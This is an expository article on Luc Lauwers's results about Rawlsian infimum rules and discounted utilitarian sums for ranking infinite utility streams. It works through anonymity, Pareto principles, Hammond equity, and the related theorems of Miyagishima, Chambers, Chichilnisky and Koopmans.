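# Luc Lauwers on Rawlsian and utilitarian rules for an infinite population

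## The question Lauwers asked, and why equal treatment conflicts with strong Pareto

Welfare economists look for rules that rank societies by how well their members fare. Two classic examples are the utilitarian rule, which ranks societies by total welfare, and the maximin rule, which ranks them by the welfare of their worst-off member. Economists usually associate maximin with John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Any finite population has a welfare total and a worst-off member, so the dispute between the two rules is an ethical one about how far large gains to the better-off may outweigh losses to the worse-off.

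The Rawlsian and utilitarian rules are difficult to apply to an infinite population. A planner choosing a savings rate or a climate policy knows of no last generation, and economists commonly model the future as an endless sequence of generations. Total welfare may then be infinite under many different policies, and there may be no worst-off generation, since welfare levels can fall towards a floor that no generation reaches. In *Rawlsian equity and generalised utilitarianism with an infinite population*, Luc Lauwers (1996) asked what happens to the two rules in this setting and which principles support each.

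The paper is an eight-page note in volume 9 of the journal *Economic Theory*, which received it in November 1993 and a revised version in July 1995. (EconPapers dates the issue to 1996, but Lauwers's later work cites the paper as 1997.) Its abstract reports four findings. In a finite population, an objective function (a rule that gives each society one real number) can both treat everybody alike and register every individual gain, but in an infinite population no objective function can do both. Keeping equal treatment leads to a Rawlsian rule, which ranks societies by the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of their welfare levels. Keeping sensitivity to every gain leads to a discounted sum, whose weights have a finite total. The infimum rule is compatible with comparisons of welfare levels, and the discounted sum with comparisons of gains and losses.

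The Rawlsian rule here is the infimum rule, not leximin, which refines maximin by breaking ties between the worst-off by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. The account of Lauwers's theorems below draws on the paper's abstract, the survey *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers 2014), and later authors' discussions of the theorems.

### Streams, anonymity and Pareto

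An infinite utility stream is a bounded list of numbers x = (x1, x2, x3, ...), one welfare level for each generation. In the survey, each generation lives for one period and its number is its average well-being. Population size is constant, and inequality within a generation is ignored. A social welfare order ranks all streams, completely and transitively. A social welfare function (Lauwers's "objective function") also gives each stream a real number, higher for better streams.

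Equal treatment is expressed as anonymity, which means that it makes no difference which generation has which welfare level. With two generations, (3, 5) and (5, 3) are equally good. With infinitely many generations, anonymity has two versions. Finite anonymity requires indifference when finitely many generations swap levels. Full anonymity, which many authors call strong anonymity, requires indifference to any rearrangement, including one that moves infinitely many generations. Suppose that the first generation swaps with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. The stream (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) becomes (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Full anonymity requires these two streams to be equally good, but finite anonymity alone does not.

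Pareto principles concern changes in which some generations gain and none lose. Strong Pareto ranks (3, 6) above (3, 5) because one generation gains and the other loses nothing. Weak Pareto requires a strict preference only when every generation gains, as in the move from (3, 5) to (4, 6). Uniform Pareto requires it only when every generation gains at least some fixed positive amount. For two generations, weak and uniform Pareto are equivalent, since the smaller of the two gains can serve as the fixed amount. In an infinite stream, the gains can be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Every generation then gains, but no fixed positive amount is small enough for all of them to gain at least that much, so weak Pareto applies and uniform Pareto does not.

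The remaining axioms concern what the numbers mean. Given two societies of two generations, p = (0, 16) and q = (4, 9), maximin ranks q higher and the sum ranks p higher.

Under ordinal level comparability, the only meaningful information is who is better off than whom, so applying the same increasing transformation to all utilities must not change the ranking. Taking square roots turns p = (0, 16) into (0, 4) and q = (4, 9) into (2, 3). Maximin still ranks q above p. The sum favoured p by 16 to 13 but now favours q by 5 to 4, so it depends on information that is meaningless under this axiom.

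Under cardinal unit comparability, only gains and losses have meaning. The ranking must therefore stay the same when a planner shifts each generation's zero point separately and rescales all units together. Adding 20 to the first generation's numbers in both societies gives (20, 16) for p and (24, 9) for q. The sum is still higher in p, by the same margin of three. This time the maximin ranking reverses, because the lowest level is now 16 in p and 9 in q.

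### What a finite population allows

Maximin, leximin and the utilitarian sum are all anonymous in a finite population, because reordering a list doesn't change its lowest entry, its entries in ascending order, or its total. Maximin fails strong Pareto because it is indifferent between (0, 16) and (0, 20), but leximin and the sum satisfy it. The sum is also an objective function, whereas leximin is only a ranking. No real-valued function represents leximin even for two generations, because it would have to assign a separate interval of the number line to each of the uncountably many possible worst levels, and the line contains only countably many separate intervals.

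D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved two classic theorems that show how close the two rules are. Each theorem derives one rule from a short list of axioms, and both lists contain anonymity, strong Pareto and an independence condition, by which the ranking of two social states depends only on people's utilities in those states. These axioms and cardinal unit comparability together yield the utilitarian sum. Replacing cardinal unit comparability with ordinal level comparability, and adding two mild conditions that the sum also satisfies, yields leximin.

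Suppose first that only gains and losses are comparable, and compare p and q using a third society, (4, 12), which has the same total as p. Subtracting 12 from the second generation's numbers turns p into (0, 4) and (4, 12) into (4, 0). Anonymity makes these equally good, so p and (4, 12) are equally good too. By strong Pareto, (4, 12) is better than q = (4, 9). Hence p is better than q, which is the utilitarian ranking, although none of the axioms involves a sum.

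Now suppose that only levels are comparable. Some increasing rescaling turns 0, 4, 9 and 16 into any other four numbers in ascending order, so the ranking of p and q determines the ranking in every conflict of the same shape, however large the one generation's gain and however small the other's loss. A tie is impossible, because if p tied with (4, 9) it would also tie with (4, 10), which strong Pareto ranks above (4, 9). The rule must therefore favour the worse-off generation in every such conflict or the better-off one in every such conflict. The first extra condition, separability, extends this result to larger populations by ignoring people who are indifferent between the states being compared. The second, minimal equity, excludes only leximax, the mirror image of leximin that gives priority to the best-off, which leaves leximin as the only possible rule.

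D'Aspremont and Gevers did not think that the choice between the rules should depend on how hard information is to obtain. They thought it more natural to assume that, once a planner can compare people's welfare at all, both levels and gains are comparable. Their theorems still show that in a finite population, Rawlsians and utilitarians can both accept anonymity and strong Pareto and differ only about what information the ranking uses. In an infinite population they cannot accept both, because anonymity conflicts with strong Pareto.

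### The conflict

Let a = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Raising only the second generation from 0 to 1 gives b = (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). One generation gains and none loses, so strong Pareto ranks b strictly above a.

But b is also a rearrangement of a, because both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros. To get b from a, let generation 1 keep its level and give generation 2 the level that generation 3 had in a. Each odd generation from 3 on then takes the level of the next odd generation, and each even generation from 4 on takes the level of the previous even generation. Each level in a goes to exactly one generation. Full anonymity therefore makes a and b equally good, which contradicts strong Pareto.

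An objective function f would have to satisfy f(b) > f(a) and f(b) = f(a) at once. The same conflict arises for rankings that assign no numbers, even those that leave most pairs of streams unranked. The argument uses no sum, limit or continuity, and it does not require completeness or transitivity.

No finite list can produce such a pair. Rearranging a finite list leaves its total unchanged, while making one member better off and no one worse off raises the total, so a rearrangement is never a Pareto improvement. In a finite list of zeros and ones, the total is the number of ones, and changing a zero to a one raises it by one. But a and b each contain infinitely many ones, so the change from one to the other leaves the count infinite.

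The conflict with strong Pareto arises because the example moves levels along an endless chain, in which generation 2 takes from 3, which takes from 5, which takes from 7, and so on. Every generation on this chain that gives up a one receives a one from further along, and there is no last generation to bear the loss. In a finite population such a chain must close into a loop, and if anyone on a loop gains, someone else on it loses. Mathematicians call a permutation cyclic if every position returns to its start after finitely many repetitions, and Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, accordingly calls these permutations Pareto-compatible. A cyclic permutation can still move infinitely many generations. The endless swapping of neighbours described earlier does so in closed loops of two, and indifference to it is consistent with strong Pareto.

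Lauwers had worked on the clash since at least 1993, when he wrote an unpublished manuscript on strong Pareto and time neutrality. The example and the statement of the incompatibility in *Infinite utility and temporal neutrality*, a philosophy article, come from that manuscript. Lauwers (1998) returned to the subject in *Intertemporal objective functions*, subtitled "Strong Pareto versus anonymity". In *A complete and strongly anonymous leximin relation on infinite streams*, Asheim and Zuber (2012) credit the result for full anonymity to *Sacrificing the Patrol* by Van Liedekerke and Lauwers (1997).

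Weakening strong Pareto to weak Pareto does not remove the conflict. In the 2014 survey Lauwers gives an example, due to Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel, in which rearranging the levels makes every generation strictly better off. The generations stand in the order ..., 5, 3, 1, 2, 4, 6, and so on. The odd generations have levels 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, and the even ones have 2 − 1/2, 2 − 1/4, 2 − 1/6 and so on, so levels rise from left to right. If each generation then gets the level of its right-hand neighbour, generation 3 goes from 1/3 to 1, generation 1 from 1 to 1.5, and generation 2 from 1.5 to 1.75. Every generation gains, although the set of levels is unchanged. Uniform Pareto does not apply to this case, because the gains shrink towards zero for distant generations.

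There is reason to suspect that full anonymity causes the conflict. Van Liedekerke and Lauwers compared a stream in which 99 of every 100 generations are at level 1 and the last is at 0 with a stream in which only one of every 100 is at level 1 and the rest are at 0. Both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so full anonymity ranks them as equally good. Lauwers (2011), in *Strong anonymity and infinite streams*, explains why this is hard to accept. In a finite population, anonymity guarantees equal treatment of individuals and of equally large groups, because a rearrangement cannot change a group's share of the population. For an endless sequence, the natural counterpart of that share is asymptotic density, the limit of the group's share among the first t generations as t grows, but an infinite rearrangement can change a group's density from 0 to 1.

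Lauwers considers this an objection only when the population has a fixed order, as generations do. In an unordered collection of individuals, density merely reflects the order in which someone happened to list them, so a rule should ignore it, as full anonymity requires. Density matters for generations because an event that happens once a week is different from one that happens once a year, even though both happen infinitely often over an endless future.

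Finite anonymity avoids the difficulty, since finitely many swaps leave every density unchanged. Such swaps also cannot turn a into b, so the short proof above does not apply to finite anonymity. The abstract of the 1997 note does not specify which kind of "anonymity" is meant, but later authors proved that no objective function can combine even finite anonymity with strong Pareto.

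## Keeping anonymity: the infimum rule

A planner who insists on full anonymity can rank streams by the function W(x) = inf x. The infimum is the highest level that no generation falls below. In (0.2, 1, 1, 1, ...) it is 0.2, the welfare of the worst-off generation. The stream (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) has no worst-off generation, but its infimum is 0. Every bounded stream has an infimum, so the rule can rank any two of them.

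The infimum rule satisfies full anonymity because rearranging a stream leaves its infimum unchanged. It also satisfies uniform Pareto, since a gain of at least 0.1 for every generation raises the infimum by at least 0.1. It is sup-norm continuous, because if no generation's level changes by more than 0.01, the infimum doesn't either. It is also monotonic, meaning a stream never becomes worse when some generations gain and none lose. It violates strong Pareto, because (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) and (0, 5, 5, 5, ...) both have an infimum of 0 and therefore tie.

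Other functions, such as the limit inferior, have the same properties. The limit inferior is the limit, as n grows, of the infimum from generation n onwards. For (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) it is 1, because the zero drops out once n passes 1. Lauwers notes in the 2014 survey that the infimum and the limit inferior both satisfy full anonymity, monotonicity, sup-norm continuity and Hammond equity. A theorem that singles out the infimum therefore needs a further axiom that the limit inferior violates.

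According to Miyagishima's *On the Rawlsian social ordering over infinite utility streams* (2012), Lauwers's theorem uses completeness, full anonymity, Hammond equity and a condition called the repetition-approximation principle. The proof relies on Peter Diamond's 1965 result that a complete ranking has a numerical representation if it is sup-norm continuous and suitably monotonic. The idea is to compare a stream x with constant streams (c, c, c, ...). When c is the infimum of x, the constant stream is no better than x, and when c is the supremum (the least upper bound), it is no worse. Continuity rules out a jump from worse to better as c rises, so some constant stream ties with x, and its level can serve as the value of x. It remains to show that this level is always the infimum.

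### How much Hammond equity assumes

Hammond equity concerns two generations whose levels change while all others stay the same. Suppose they start at (5, 1). In the standard version, a move to (3, 2) does not make the stream worse, because the worse-off generation gains and remains the worse-off of the two. The axiom does not limit how much the better-off generation can lose, so a move to (1.02, 1.01) is also no worse, although one generation loses 3.98 and the other gains 0.01.

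Alcantud and García-Sanz (2010), in *Evaluations of infinite utility streams*, compare four versions of the axiom and show that Lauwers's implies the other three. They also show that Lauwers's version conflicts with a very modest requirement: for at least one pair of levels, raising the first generation of a constant stream from the lower level to the higher should be an improvement. The conflict arises only if Lauwers's version applies even when the worse-off generation gains nothing. A move from (5, 1) to (1, 1) then counts as no worse, although one generation loses four units and nobody benefits. Philosophers call such a change levelling down, and many see approval of it as an objection to egalitarian principles.

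Lauwers's version is so strong that, in a finite population, combining it with monotonicity and weak Pareto gives maximin, even without anonymity. Monotonicity makes (5, 1) at least as good as (1, 1), and Lauwers's version makes (1, 1) at least as good as (5, 1), so the two tie. Applying the same step to one member after another shows that any finite list ties with the list in which everybody has its lowest level. Weak Pareto then ranks these constant lists by their common level. Leximin ranks (5, 1) above (1, 1), so it violates Lauwers's version, although it satisfies the standard one.

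Sup-norm continuity removes most of the difference between this version and the milder, standard one that a defender might prefer. Under the standard version, (1 + 2e, 1 + e) is no worse than (5, 1) for every small positive e, so by continuity (1, 1) is no worse either. A still milder version covers only moves that make the two generations exactly equal. Alcantud and García-Sanz show that, given monotonicity, it implies the standard one. For example, (2, 2) is no worse than (5, 1), and raising one generation from 2 to 4 cannot make it worse, so (4, 2) is no worse than (5, 1). Anyone who accepts monotonicity, continuity and the apparently modest claim that equalising is never worse must therefore also accept levelling down.

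In an infinite population, Hammond equity alone does not imply the infimum rule. Each application changes two generations, so any finite number of applications leaves infinitely many generations unchanged. The limit inferior satisfies the axiom trivially, since changing two generations cannot affect it. Deriving the infimum rule requires some principle that extends conclusions about finitely many generations to all of them.

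### From finitely many generations to all of them

The name of the repetition-approximation principle suggests how Lauwers did this. Let x(n) be the stream that repeats the first n entries of x forever. For example, if x = (0, 1, 1, 1, ...), then x(3) = (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, ...). A natural formulation of the principle is that x is at least as good as y if x(n) is at least as good as y for all large n, and y is at least as good as x if y is at least as good as x(n) for all large n.

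The infimum rule satisfies this condition. The infimum of x(n) is the lowest of the first n entries of x, and it converges to the infimum of x as n grows. The limit inferior violates the condition. If x = (0, 1, 1, 1, ...), every x(n) contains infinitely many zeros and so has a limit inferior of 0. The constant stream (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, ...) therefore ranks above every x(n), and the condition requires it to be at least as good as x. But x has a limit inferior of 1, so it ranks above the constant stream.

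On this reading, the axioms lead to the infimum rule by a short argument, which is a reconstruction and may differ from Lauwers's own proof. Let z = (1, 0, 0, 0, ...). For n of 2 or more, z(n) contains infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so by full anonymity it ties with (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). The repetition principle then implies that z ties with (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) too. Lauwers's version of Hammond equity allows the planner to lower the first generation of z from 1 to 0, and monotonicity implies that the result is no better, so z also ties with (0, 0, 0, ...). Therefore (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) ties with (0, 0, 0, ...), even though infinitely many generations are one unit better off in the first.

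The same reasoning applies to any two levels, and upper and lower bounds extend it to all streams. Each x(n) is at least as good as a constant stream at the lowest level in x(n). It is no better than a stream made up of infinitely many entries at that level and infinitely many at the highest level in x(n), and such a stream is as good as the constant one. The value of x(n) is therefore the lowest of the first n entries of x. By the repetition principle and continuity, the value of x is its infimum.

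The first step of this argument is the most questionable. In z, a single generation is at level 1, whereas in (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) half of them are. The repetition principle replaces an event that happens once with one that recurs for ever, and full anonymity then makes rare and frequent recurrence equivalent. Lauwers later doubted full anonymity for generations in sequence because it disregards frequency in this way, and those doubts apply here.

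Miyagishima's theorem avoids both of these assumptions. It characterises the infimum rule by the standard version of Hammond equity, uniform Pareto, sup-norm continuity and Preference Consistency. Preference Consistency requires u to be at least as good as v if, for every sufficiently large T, replacing the first T entries of v with those of u does not make v worse. Beyond these axioms, the theorem assumes only that the ranking is reflexive and transitive. Completeness and full anonymity, which Lauwers assumed, follow from the axioms.

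To illustrate the proof, let u = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, ...) and v = (0.2, 1, 1, 1, ...). The infimum is higher in u, so the proof must show that u is better, although every generation except the first prefers v. It uses a third stream, m = (0.35, 0.35, 0.35, ...), at the midpoint of the two infima.

The first three generations of v are at (0.2, 1, 1). By Hammond equity, changing these to (0.25, 0.3, 1) does not make the stream worse, even though the second generation loses 0.7 and the first gains only 0.05. Applying Hammond equity again, to the first and third generations, gives (0.28, 0.3, 0.33). All three are now below 0.35. Raising them to 0.35 cannot make the stream worse, because uniform Pareto and continuity imply monotonicity. Hence (0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 1, 1, ...) is at least as good as v.

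The same argument works for a longer opening segment. With a million generations, the first must gain almost a million times and still end below 0.35, which is possible because each gain can be as small as the planner likes. So for every T, replacing the first T entries of v with 0.35 does not make v worse. Preference Consistency then implies that m is at least as good as v. Every generation has 0.15 more in u than in m, so u is strictly better than m by uniform Pareto and strictly better than v by transitivity.

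Suppose two streams u and v have the same infimum. By the argument just given, adding a small positive amount e to every entry of u makes it strictly better than v. Letting e shrink to zero, u is at least as good as v by continuity. The same argument with u and v exchanged shows that v is at least as good as u, so they tie.

Preference Consistency is crucial because it takes the proof from losses for finitely many generations to losses for infinitely many. It also excludes the limit inferior. Replacing the first T entries of (1, 1, 1, ...) with zeros leaves the limit inferior at 1 for every T, so the axiom would require (0, 0, 0, ...) to be at least as good as (1, 1, 1, ...). Whether excluding it favours the infimum depends on which extreme seems worse. The limit inferior allows a planner to sacrifice the first million generations for a slight permanent gain to the rest. Under the infimum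 rule, a slight gain to one worst-off generation can outweigh large losses to all the others.

### A derivation without an egalitarian axiom

A sceptic may see little support for the infimum rule in either theorem, because Hammond equity already assumes so much priority for the worse-off. Miyagishima's second theorem replaces Hammond equity with the Weak Harm Principle, which Lombardi, Miyagishima and Veneziani (2013), in *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Harm Principle*, trace to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Suppose society prefers u to v, and one generation then suffers a loss in both while nobody else's welfare changes. If that generation is still better off in u than in v, society must not switch to a strict preference for v. Lombardi and colleagues argue that such a switch would punish the generation twice, first through the loss and then through the change in society's preference.

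The utilitarian sum violates the principle. It ranks (10, 2) above (4, 5), by 12 to 9. If the first generation falls to 5 in the first society and to 3 in the second, the totals become 7 and 8. The sum now ranks the second society higher, although the first generation, which suffered the loss, is better off in the first society.

The principle does not mention inequality, but together with anonymity it leads towards maximin. Suppose that society preferred (1, 9) to (4, 5), and that the second generation then fell from 9 to 3.5 in the first case and from 5 to 3 in the second. That generation is still better off in the first case, so under the principle society may not strictly prefer (4, 3) to (1, 3.5). But by anonymity (4, 3) is as good as (3, 4), in which both generations are better off than in (1, 3.5), so society must strictly prefer (4, 3). This contradiction shows that society cannot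 prefer (1, 9) to (4, 5), so a complete ranking must make (4, 5) at least as good.

For infinite streams, Miyagishima's second theorem combines the Weak Harm Principle with completeness, finite anonymity, uniform Pareto, sup-norm continuity and Preference Consistency, and again obtains the infimum rule. Lombardi and colleagues prove that the principle and Hammond equity are logically independent even when anonymity holds, so the principle is not a restatement of Hammond equity. The derivation supports the infimum rule from outside egalitarian thought, but it relies on Preference Consistency to extend the result to infinitely many generations.

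### Ordinal level comparability

Lauwers's abstract describes the infimum rule as compatible with "an infinite version" of ordinal level comparability. The qualification is necessary because increasing rescalings never change the maximin ranking for a finite population but can change the infimum ranking for an infinite one. The infimum may be a level that no generation has, and a rescaling with a jump can then separate it from the levels that approach it.

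Let x = (2, 3/2, 4/3, ...) and y = (1, 1, 1, ...). Both have infimum 1, so the infimum rule ranks them equally. An increasing rescaling that leaves every level up to 1 unchanged and adds 1 to every level above it turns x into (3, 5/2, 7/3, ...), which has infimum 2, and leaves y unchanged. The rule then ranks x strictly above y.

Requiring the rescaling to be continuous solves the problem, since the infimum of the rescaled levels is then the rescaled infimum. A rescaling with jumps can break ties, but it can't reverse a strict ranking. If x has a higher infimum than y, some generation in y is below every generation in x by a fixed margin, and it stays below them after any strictly increasing rescaling. Still, the infimum rule uses slightly more than ordinal information, because it treats levels that approach 1 as equivalent to 1.

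### Gains that do not count

The main objection to the infimum rule is that it is indifferent to enormous numbers of gains. In the survey, Lauwers points out that (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) ties with (0, 0, 0, ...), although every generation is strictly better off in the first stream. The rule therefore violates weak Pareto. A defender can reply that these gains shrink towards zero, and that any fully anonymous rule must violate weak Pareto somewhere. This reply does not help with (0, 1, 1, 1, ...), which also ties with (0, 0, 0, ...) although every generation but the first gains a full unit. More generally, if one generation will be at level 0 whatever the planner does, and no policy takes anyone below that, the rule is indifferent between all policies, however they affect everyone else.

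Chambers (2009), in *Intergenerational equity*, shows how little choice remains for someone who wants a rule based on ordinal information. A numerical function that is invariant to ordinal transformations, weakly monotonic and invariant in a certain way when streams are joined together must be one of four: the infimum, the supremum, the limit inferior or the limit superior. The limit superior is the limit, as n grows, of the supremum from generation n onwards. The four rules give these values:

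| Rule | (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) | (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) | (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) | (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit inferior | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit superior | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Supremum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the supremum ranks (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) above the zero stream, but it ties (0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ...) with (1, 1, 1, ...), even though every generation is better off in the second stream. All four rules violate weak Pareto, so the objection applies to the whole family. Alcantud and García-Sanz (2009), in *A comment on "Intergenerational equity"*, add one axiom at a time to Chambers's list to single out each rule. Hammond equity excludes the supremum because making the best-off generation worse off can lower the supremum. Choosing the infimum over the two limits requires something like Preference Consistency.

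Asheim and Zuber respond to the objection by breaking some of the ties with a leximin ranking that is complete and fully anonymous. The ranking first finds the limit inferior of each stream. If only finitely many generations are below that level, it lowers every generation above the limit inferior to it. If infinitely many are below it, the ranking keeps only those. In both cases the resulting levels can be put in ascending order, and the ranking compares two streams at the first place where their ordered lists differ.

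The stream (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) has limit inferior 1, and its ordered list is (0, 1, 1, 1, ...). The zero stream has the list (0, 0, 0, ...). The lists first differ in the second place, where the first stream has the higher entry, so it is better. The first entry of an ordered list always equals the infimum, so this leximin agrees with every strict preference of the infimum rule and only refines its ties. Unlike the infimum rule, however, it is not continuous in the sup norm. For every e > 0, however small, (e, e, e, ...) ranks above (0, 1, 1, 1, ...), but at e = 0 the preference reverses. Lombardi and colleagues regard continuity as a practical advantage of the infimum rule, because it prevents small errors in measuring welfare from overturning a judgement.

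Many ties remain, including the one in the original objection. The limit inferior of (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) is 0, so the method lowers every generation to 0 and the stream still ties with the zero stream, as does (1, 0, 0, 0, ...). Asheim and Zuber defend this by restricting strong Pareto to streams that can be rearranged in ascending order. (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) cannot be, because the 1 must occupy some finite place, with infinitely many zeros after it. They suggest that someone who gives absolute priority to the worse-off may reasonably disregard a generation that is better off than infinitely many others. This is plausible for (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), where only one generation gains, but much less so for (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...), where it means disregarding every generation.

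Lauwers's survey suggests using a fully anonymous function only as a first step. Such a function leaves many streams tied, so a planner could find the policies it ranks highest and then choose among them by a second criterion. The idea follows a 1978 proposal by John Ferejohn and Talbot Page to use principles of intergenerational equity as side conditions on discounting that would exclude gross inequities.

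If the second criterion satisfies strong Pareto, so does the combined ranking. A Pareto improvement never lowers the infimum, and if it leaves the infimum unchanged, the second criterion ranks the improved stream higher. The combined ranking then places (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) above the zero stream, which meets the objection. But because it satisfies strong Pareto, it cannot be fully anonymous. It also does not weaken the priority of the worst-off, because the second criterion applies only to ties. It still ranks (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, ...) above (0.49, 100, 100, 100, ...).

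## Keeping strong Pareto: the discounted sum

By Lauwers's second theorem, a planner who insists on strong Pareto arrives at a discounted sum, which multiplies each generation's welfare by a positive weight and adds up the results. The weights have a finite total, so the sum exists for every bounded stream. With weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the value of (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) is 1/2 and that of (0, 0, 0, ...) is 0, whereas the infimum rule ranks the two streams equally.

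The term "generalised utilitarianism", used in the title of the 1997 note, has two meanings in the literature. D'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, uses it for a sum whose weights may differ from person to person, which doesn't imply anonymity. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, use it for a sum of transformed utilities, such as their square roots, which can express aversion to inequality while treating everybody alike.

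Lauwers almost certainly means a weighted sum, because the abstract pairs the rule with cardinal unit comparability, which a sum of transformed utilities generally violates. For example, the sum of square roots ranks q = (4, 9) above p = (0, 16), but if we add 20 to the first generation's utility in both, it ranks p above q, by 8.47 to 7.90. A weighted sum cannot reverse like this, because the shift adds the same amount to both totals.

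### From gains and losses to weights

In a finite population, strong Pareto and cardinal unit comparability almost imply a weighted sum. D'Aspremont shows that under these two axioms there are weights, none negative and not all zero, such that a society with a higher weighted total is always better. Some weights may be zero. For example, with two people, a rule that ranks societies by the first person's utility and uses the second person's only to break ties satisfies both axioms, but the second person's weight is zero.

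In an infinite population, completeness and sup-norm continuity exclude hierarchies of this kind. The following derivation is a reconstruction, because the abstract does not list all of Lauwers's axioms. It uses completeness, sup-norm continuity, strong Pareto and cardinal unit comparability.

Under cardinal unit comparability, subtracting y from both streams preserves their ranking, so comparing x with y is equivalent to comparing x − y with the zero stream. For example, the ranking of (3, 5, 7, 7, ...) and (4, 2, 7, 7, ...) depends only on the fact that the first stream gives generation 1 one unit less and generation 2 three units more.

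Let f(x) be the level c at which the constant stream (c, c, c, ...) ties with x. Such a level exists by continuity and monotonicity, as in the proof for the infimum rule, and strong Pareto ensures that there is only one. Suppose f(x) = c and f(y) = d. Since x ties with (c, c, c, ...), adding y to both shows that x + y ties with y + (c, c, c, ...). Since y ties with (d, d, d, ...), adding (c, c, c, ...) to both shows that y + (c, c, c, ...) ties with the constant stream at c + d. So f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Similarly, rescaling the units shows that doubling a stream doubles its value. The function f is therefore linear, and by monotonicity it is never negative for a stream without negative entries.

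The weight of generation t, written w(t), is the value of the stream that gives one unit to that generation and nothing to anyone else. By strong Pareto, every weight is positive. If x is zero after generation n, linearity gives

f(x) = w(1)x1 + w(2)x2 + ... + w(n)xn.

Giving one unit to each of the first n generations is no better than giving one unit to everybody, which has value 1. The first n weights therefore add up to at most 1. Since this holds for every n, the infinite series also sums to at most 1.

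### The part that ignores every finite group

This argument does not yet give the value of streams that never become zero. No finite number of individual gains adds up to (1, 1, 1, ...), so its value may exceed the total of the weights. In general,

f(x) = w(1)x1 + w(2)x2 + w(3)x3 + ... + φ(x),

where φ is a linear function that does not respond to changes for any finite set of generations. If the weights total 0.6, for example, φ gives the value 0.4 to (1, 1, 1, ...) and 0.4L to any stream that converges to a level L.

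Strong Pareto does not exclude φ, because the positive weights already make every individual gain count. A further axiom could exclude it by requiring that, for every c below 1, a long enough run of ones followed by zeros forever is better than (c, c, c, ...). The weights must then total 1, which leaves no weight for φ. The repetition-approximation principle, in the form given earlier, would not be enough, since a φ that measures long-run averages can satisfy it.

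The axiom that excludes φ is ethically demanding. At c = 0.99, it implies that an extra 0.01 for each generation up to some date can justify reducing every later generation to zero. In 1996 the economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a rule that keeps φ for this kind of reason. As Lauwers explains in the survey, she objected to a "dictatorship of the present", in which a strict preference between two streams can never be overturned by changing them after some sufficiently late date. The discounted sum is such a dictatorship, because the total weight of all generations after a given date shrinks towards zero as that date gets later. The limit inferior is a dictatorship of the future, because it does not depend on any opening segment, however long.

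Chichilnisky's theorem requires a ranking to avoid both dictatorships, be sup-norm continuous and satisfy an independence condition, and it yields a weighted sum plus φ. Suppose half of the value comes from a sum with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and half from the limit. A run of ones followed by zeros for ever is then worth less than 1/2, however long the run, so 0.6 for ever is better. The discounted sum alone gives a value of 0.75 to two generations at 1 followed by zeros for ever, so it ranks that stream above 0.6 for ever.

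φ is hard to specify because most streams have no limit. For (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), linearity fixes the sum of the two φ values but not the individual values. Replacing φ with the limit inferior breaks linearity, because both streams have a limit inferior of 0 while their sum, (1, 1, 1, ...), has a limit inferior of 1. A suitable φ provably exists for all bounded streams, but Lauwers showed that nobody can define one explicitly. He concludes that a planner should either restrict the rule to streams with well-defined long-run behaviour or give up linearity and use the limit inferior.

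### Why the weights are unequal

Suppose every generation had the same weight w. The first n generations would have total weight nw, which cannot exceed 1 for any n. So w would have to be zero, but strong Pareto requires it to be positive. The weights must therefore differ, and finite anonymity fails when two generations with different weights swap levels. D'Aspremont (2007), in *Formal welfarism and intergenerational equity*, notes that even this apparently minimal impartiality condition excludes a discount factor.

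The weights need not fall at every step, so generation 50 could have more weight than generation 1. But because the total is finite, the combined weight of all generations after some date is smaller than the weight of generation 1. One unit for generation 1 then outweighs one unit for each of the infinitely many generations after that date. With weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, this is true of the generations from 3 onwards.

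Chichilnisky's rule also treats individual generations unequally. Its weights have a finite total, so they cannot all be equal, and φ cannot offset this because it does not change when finitely many generations are swapped.

### Koopmans's axioms and geometric weights

In standard discounting, each weight is a fixed fraction α of the one before. Tjalling Koopmans derived this pattern in 1960 from axioms about preferences over time. Lauwers presents a 1972 version with five axioms: sup-norm continuity, monotonicity, sensitivity, independence and stationarity. Sensitivity requires that changing the first generation's level makes a difference in at least one case, which is much weaker than strong Pareto. Independence requires that trade-offs within the first two periods, or within the future, do not depend on the levels elsewhere. Stationarity requires that if two streams have the same first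 entry, deleting it and moving all later entries one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged.

The stationarity axiom makes the weights geometric. Suppose that one unit for generation 1 is worth as much as 1.25 units for generation 2. Stationarity requires these two options to stay tied when both are delayed by one period and the new first generation gets the same level in each. One unit for generation 2 is therefore worth 1.25 units for generation 3. Repeating the step gives weights in the ratio 1, 0.8, 0.64, and so on.

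In the derivation above, stationarity would also remove φ. Delaying any stream by one period and putting a zero first would multiply its value by α. For (1, 1, 1, ...), the delay lowers the value by exactly the first generation's weight, so that weight must be 1 − α. The geometric weights then total 1, leaving no weight for φ. Chichilnisky's rule therefore violates stationarity.

Koopmans's theorem gives the value of a stream as

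D(x) = (1 − α)[u(x1) + αu(x2) + α²u(x3) + ...],

where α lies between 0 and 1 and the x's are consumption levels. The function u, which converts consumption into utility, is continuous and never decreasing. Koopmans's rule is thus generalised utilitarianism in both senses, with unequal weights and transformed levels. It satisfies strong Pareto for consumption only if u is strictly increasing.

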